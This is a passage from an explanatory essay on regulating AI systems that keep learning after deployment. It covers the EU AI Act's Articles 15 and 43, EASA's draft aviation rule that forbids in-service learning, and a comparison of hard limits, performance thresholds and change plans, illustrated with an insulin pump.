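Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a bank's online learner starts rejecting most applicants from one district. It then receives few repayment records from that district, so its errors there are unlikely to be corrected. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible" and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. No monitor could check "as far as possible" on a trace. The bank could define a checkable criterion, for example by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would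 otherwise reject and comparing their repayments with the model's predictions.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's scheme, although the Act itself sets no thresholds. An inspector could judge a system against a commitment such as "accuracy will stay above 92% in every age group, measured monthly", but would have almost nothing to compare it with if the provider wrote only "the model will adapt to local conditions".

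These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act's requirements reach aircraft through aviation law. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15 but not Article 43, so the allowance for predetermined changes does not carry over automatically. This is how the draft aviation rule can forbid continued learning even though the Act provides for it.

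### Limits, thresholds and plans compared

| Source of the rule | What the developer states in advance | Learning in service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | A range for each learned parameter | Allowed within the range | Research, not FAA policy |
| ASTM F3269 | Limits on the aircraft's behaviour | Possible behind the monitor | Voluntary standard |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Performance indicators for a frozen model | Not allowed | Draft |
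| FDA change control plan | Planned changes and the test each must pass | Possible if the plan covers it | In use |
| EU AI Act | Planned changes, in the technical documentation | Allowed | In force, but high-risk duties postponed |

An insulin pump illustrates the differences. If the pump has a physical limit of 3 units an hour, a monitor can check each dose beforehand and block any that would exceed the limit, whatever the algorithm has learned. A performance threshold might require the user's blood sugar to stay in the healthy range 70% of the time. That is closer to what patients want from a pump, but it takes days or weeks to check, and a pump can meet the threshold despite a dangerous night. A documented plan might require engineers to review the algorithm every month. An auditor can confirm that they did, but the pump could still give bad doses even if every review took place on time.

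Therefore, only a physical limit, of the three, can stop a particular harmful action. It also covers the least, because a pump that never exceeds 3 units an hour can still give 2 units to someone who needs none. A good application would combine all three, with a hard limit for the monitor to enforce, a threshold for approving updates and a plan that commits the manufacturer to both.

### Do the rules keep out useful learning?

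Critics can object that rules like EASA's exclude the systems that would benefit most from learning. The NF-15B's network, for example, was meant to cope with damage that had just occurred, so a new model delivered through a documented change process a month later would come too late to help the crew.

In Halldale, EASA replies that it deliberately restricts these systems at this stage so that innovation can develop "within clearly defined and manageable safety boundaries". Low-risk uses can move faster, and suppliers can still learn from operational data between versions. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes relaxing the restrictions and argues that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding of it.

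EASA's reply is convincing for most current applications. A network that reads runway images doesn't need to learn during a landing, and a supplier loses little by retraining it every few months instead. The reply is weaker for sudden damage, where offline learning comes too late. Even then, it is uncertain how much benefit the ban prevents, because the NF-15B's original network helped much more with one simulated failure than with the other.

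The ban also slows the collection of evidence that might justify lifting it. Suppliers could reduce this problem by letting a learner update its weights in the background while a certified controller flies the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues list a similar technique, in which the controller starts learning before it is allowed to act. Engineers could then check whether the learned parameters stay within their stated ranges over thousands of ordinary flights. They would learn less about how the aircraft responds when the learner is in control, because the certified controller would have flown every recorded flight.
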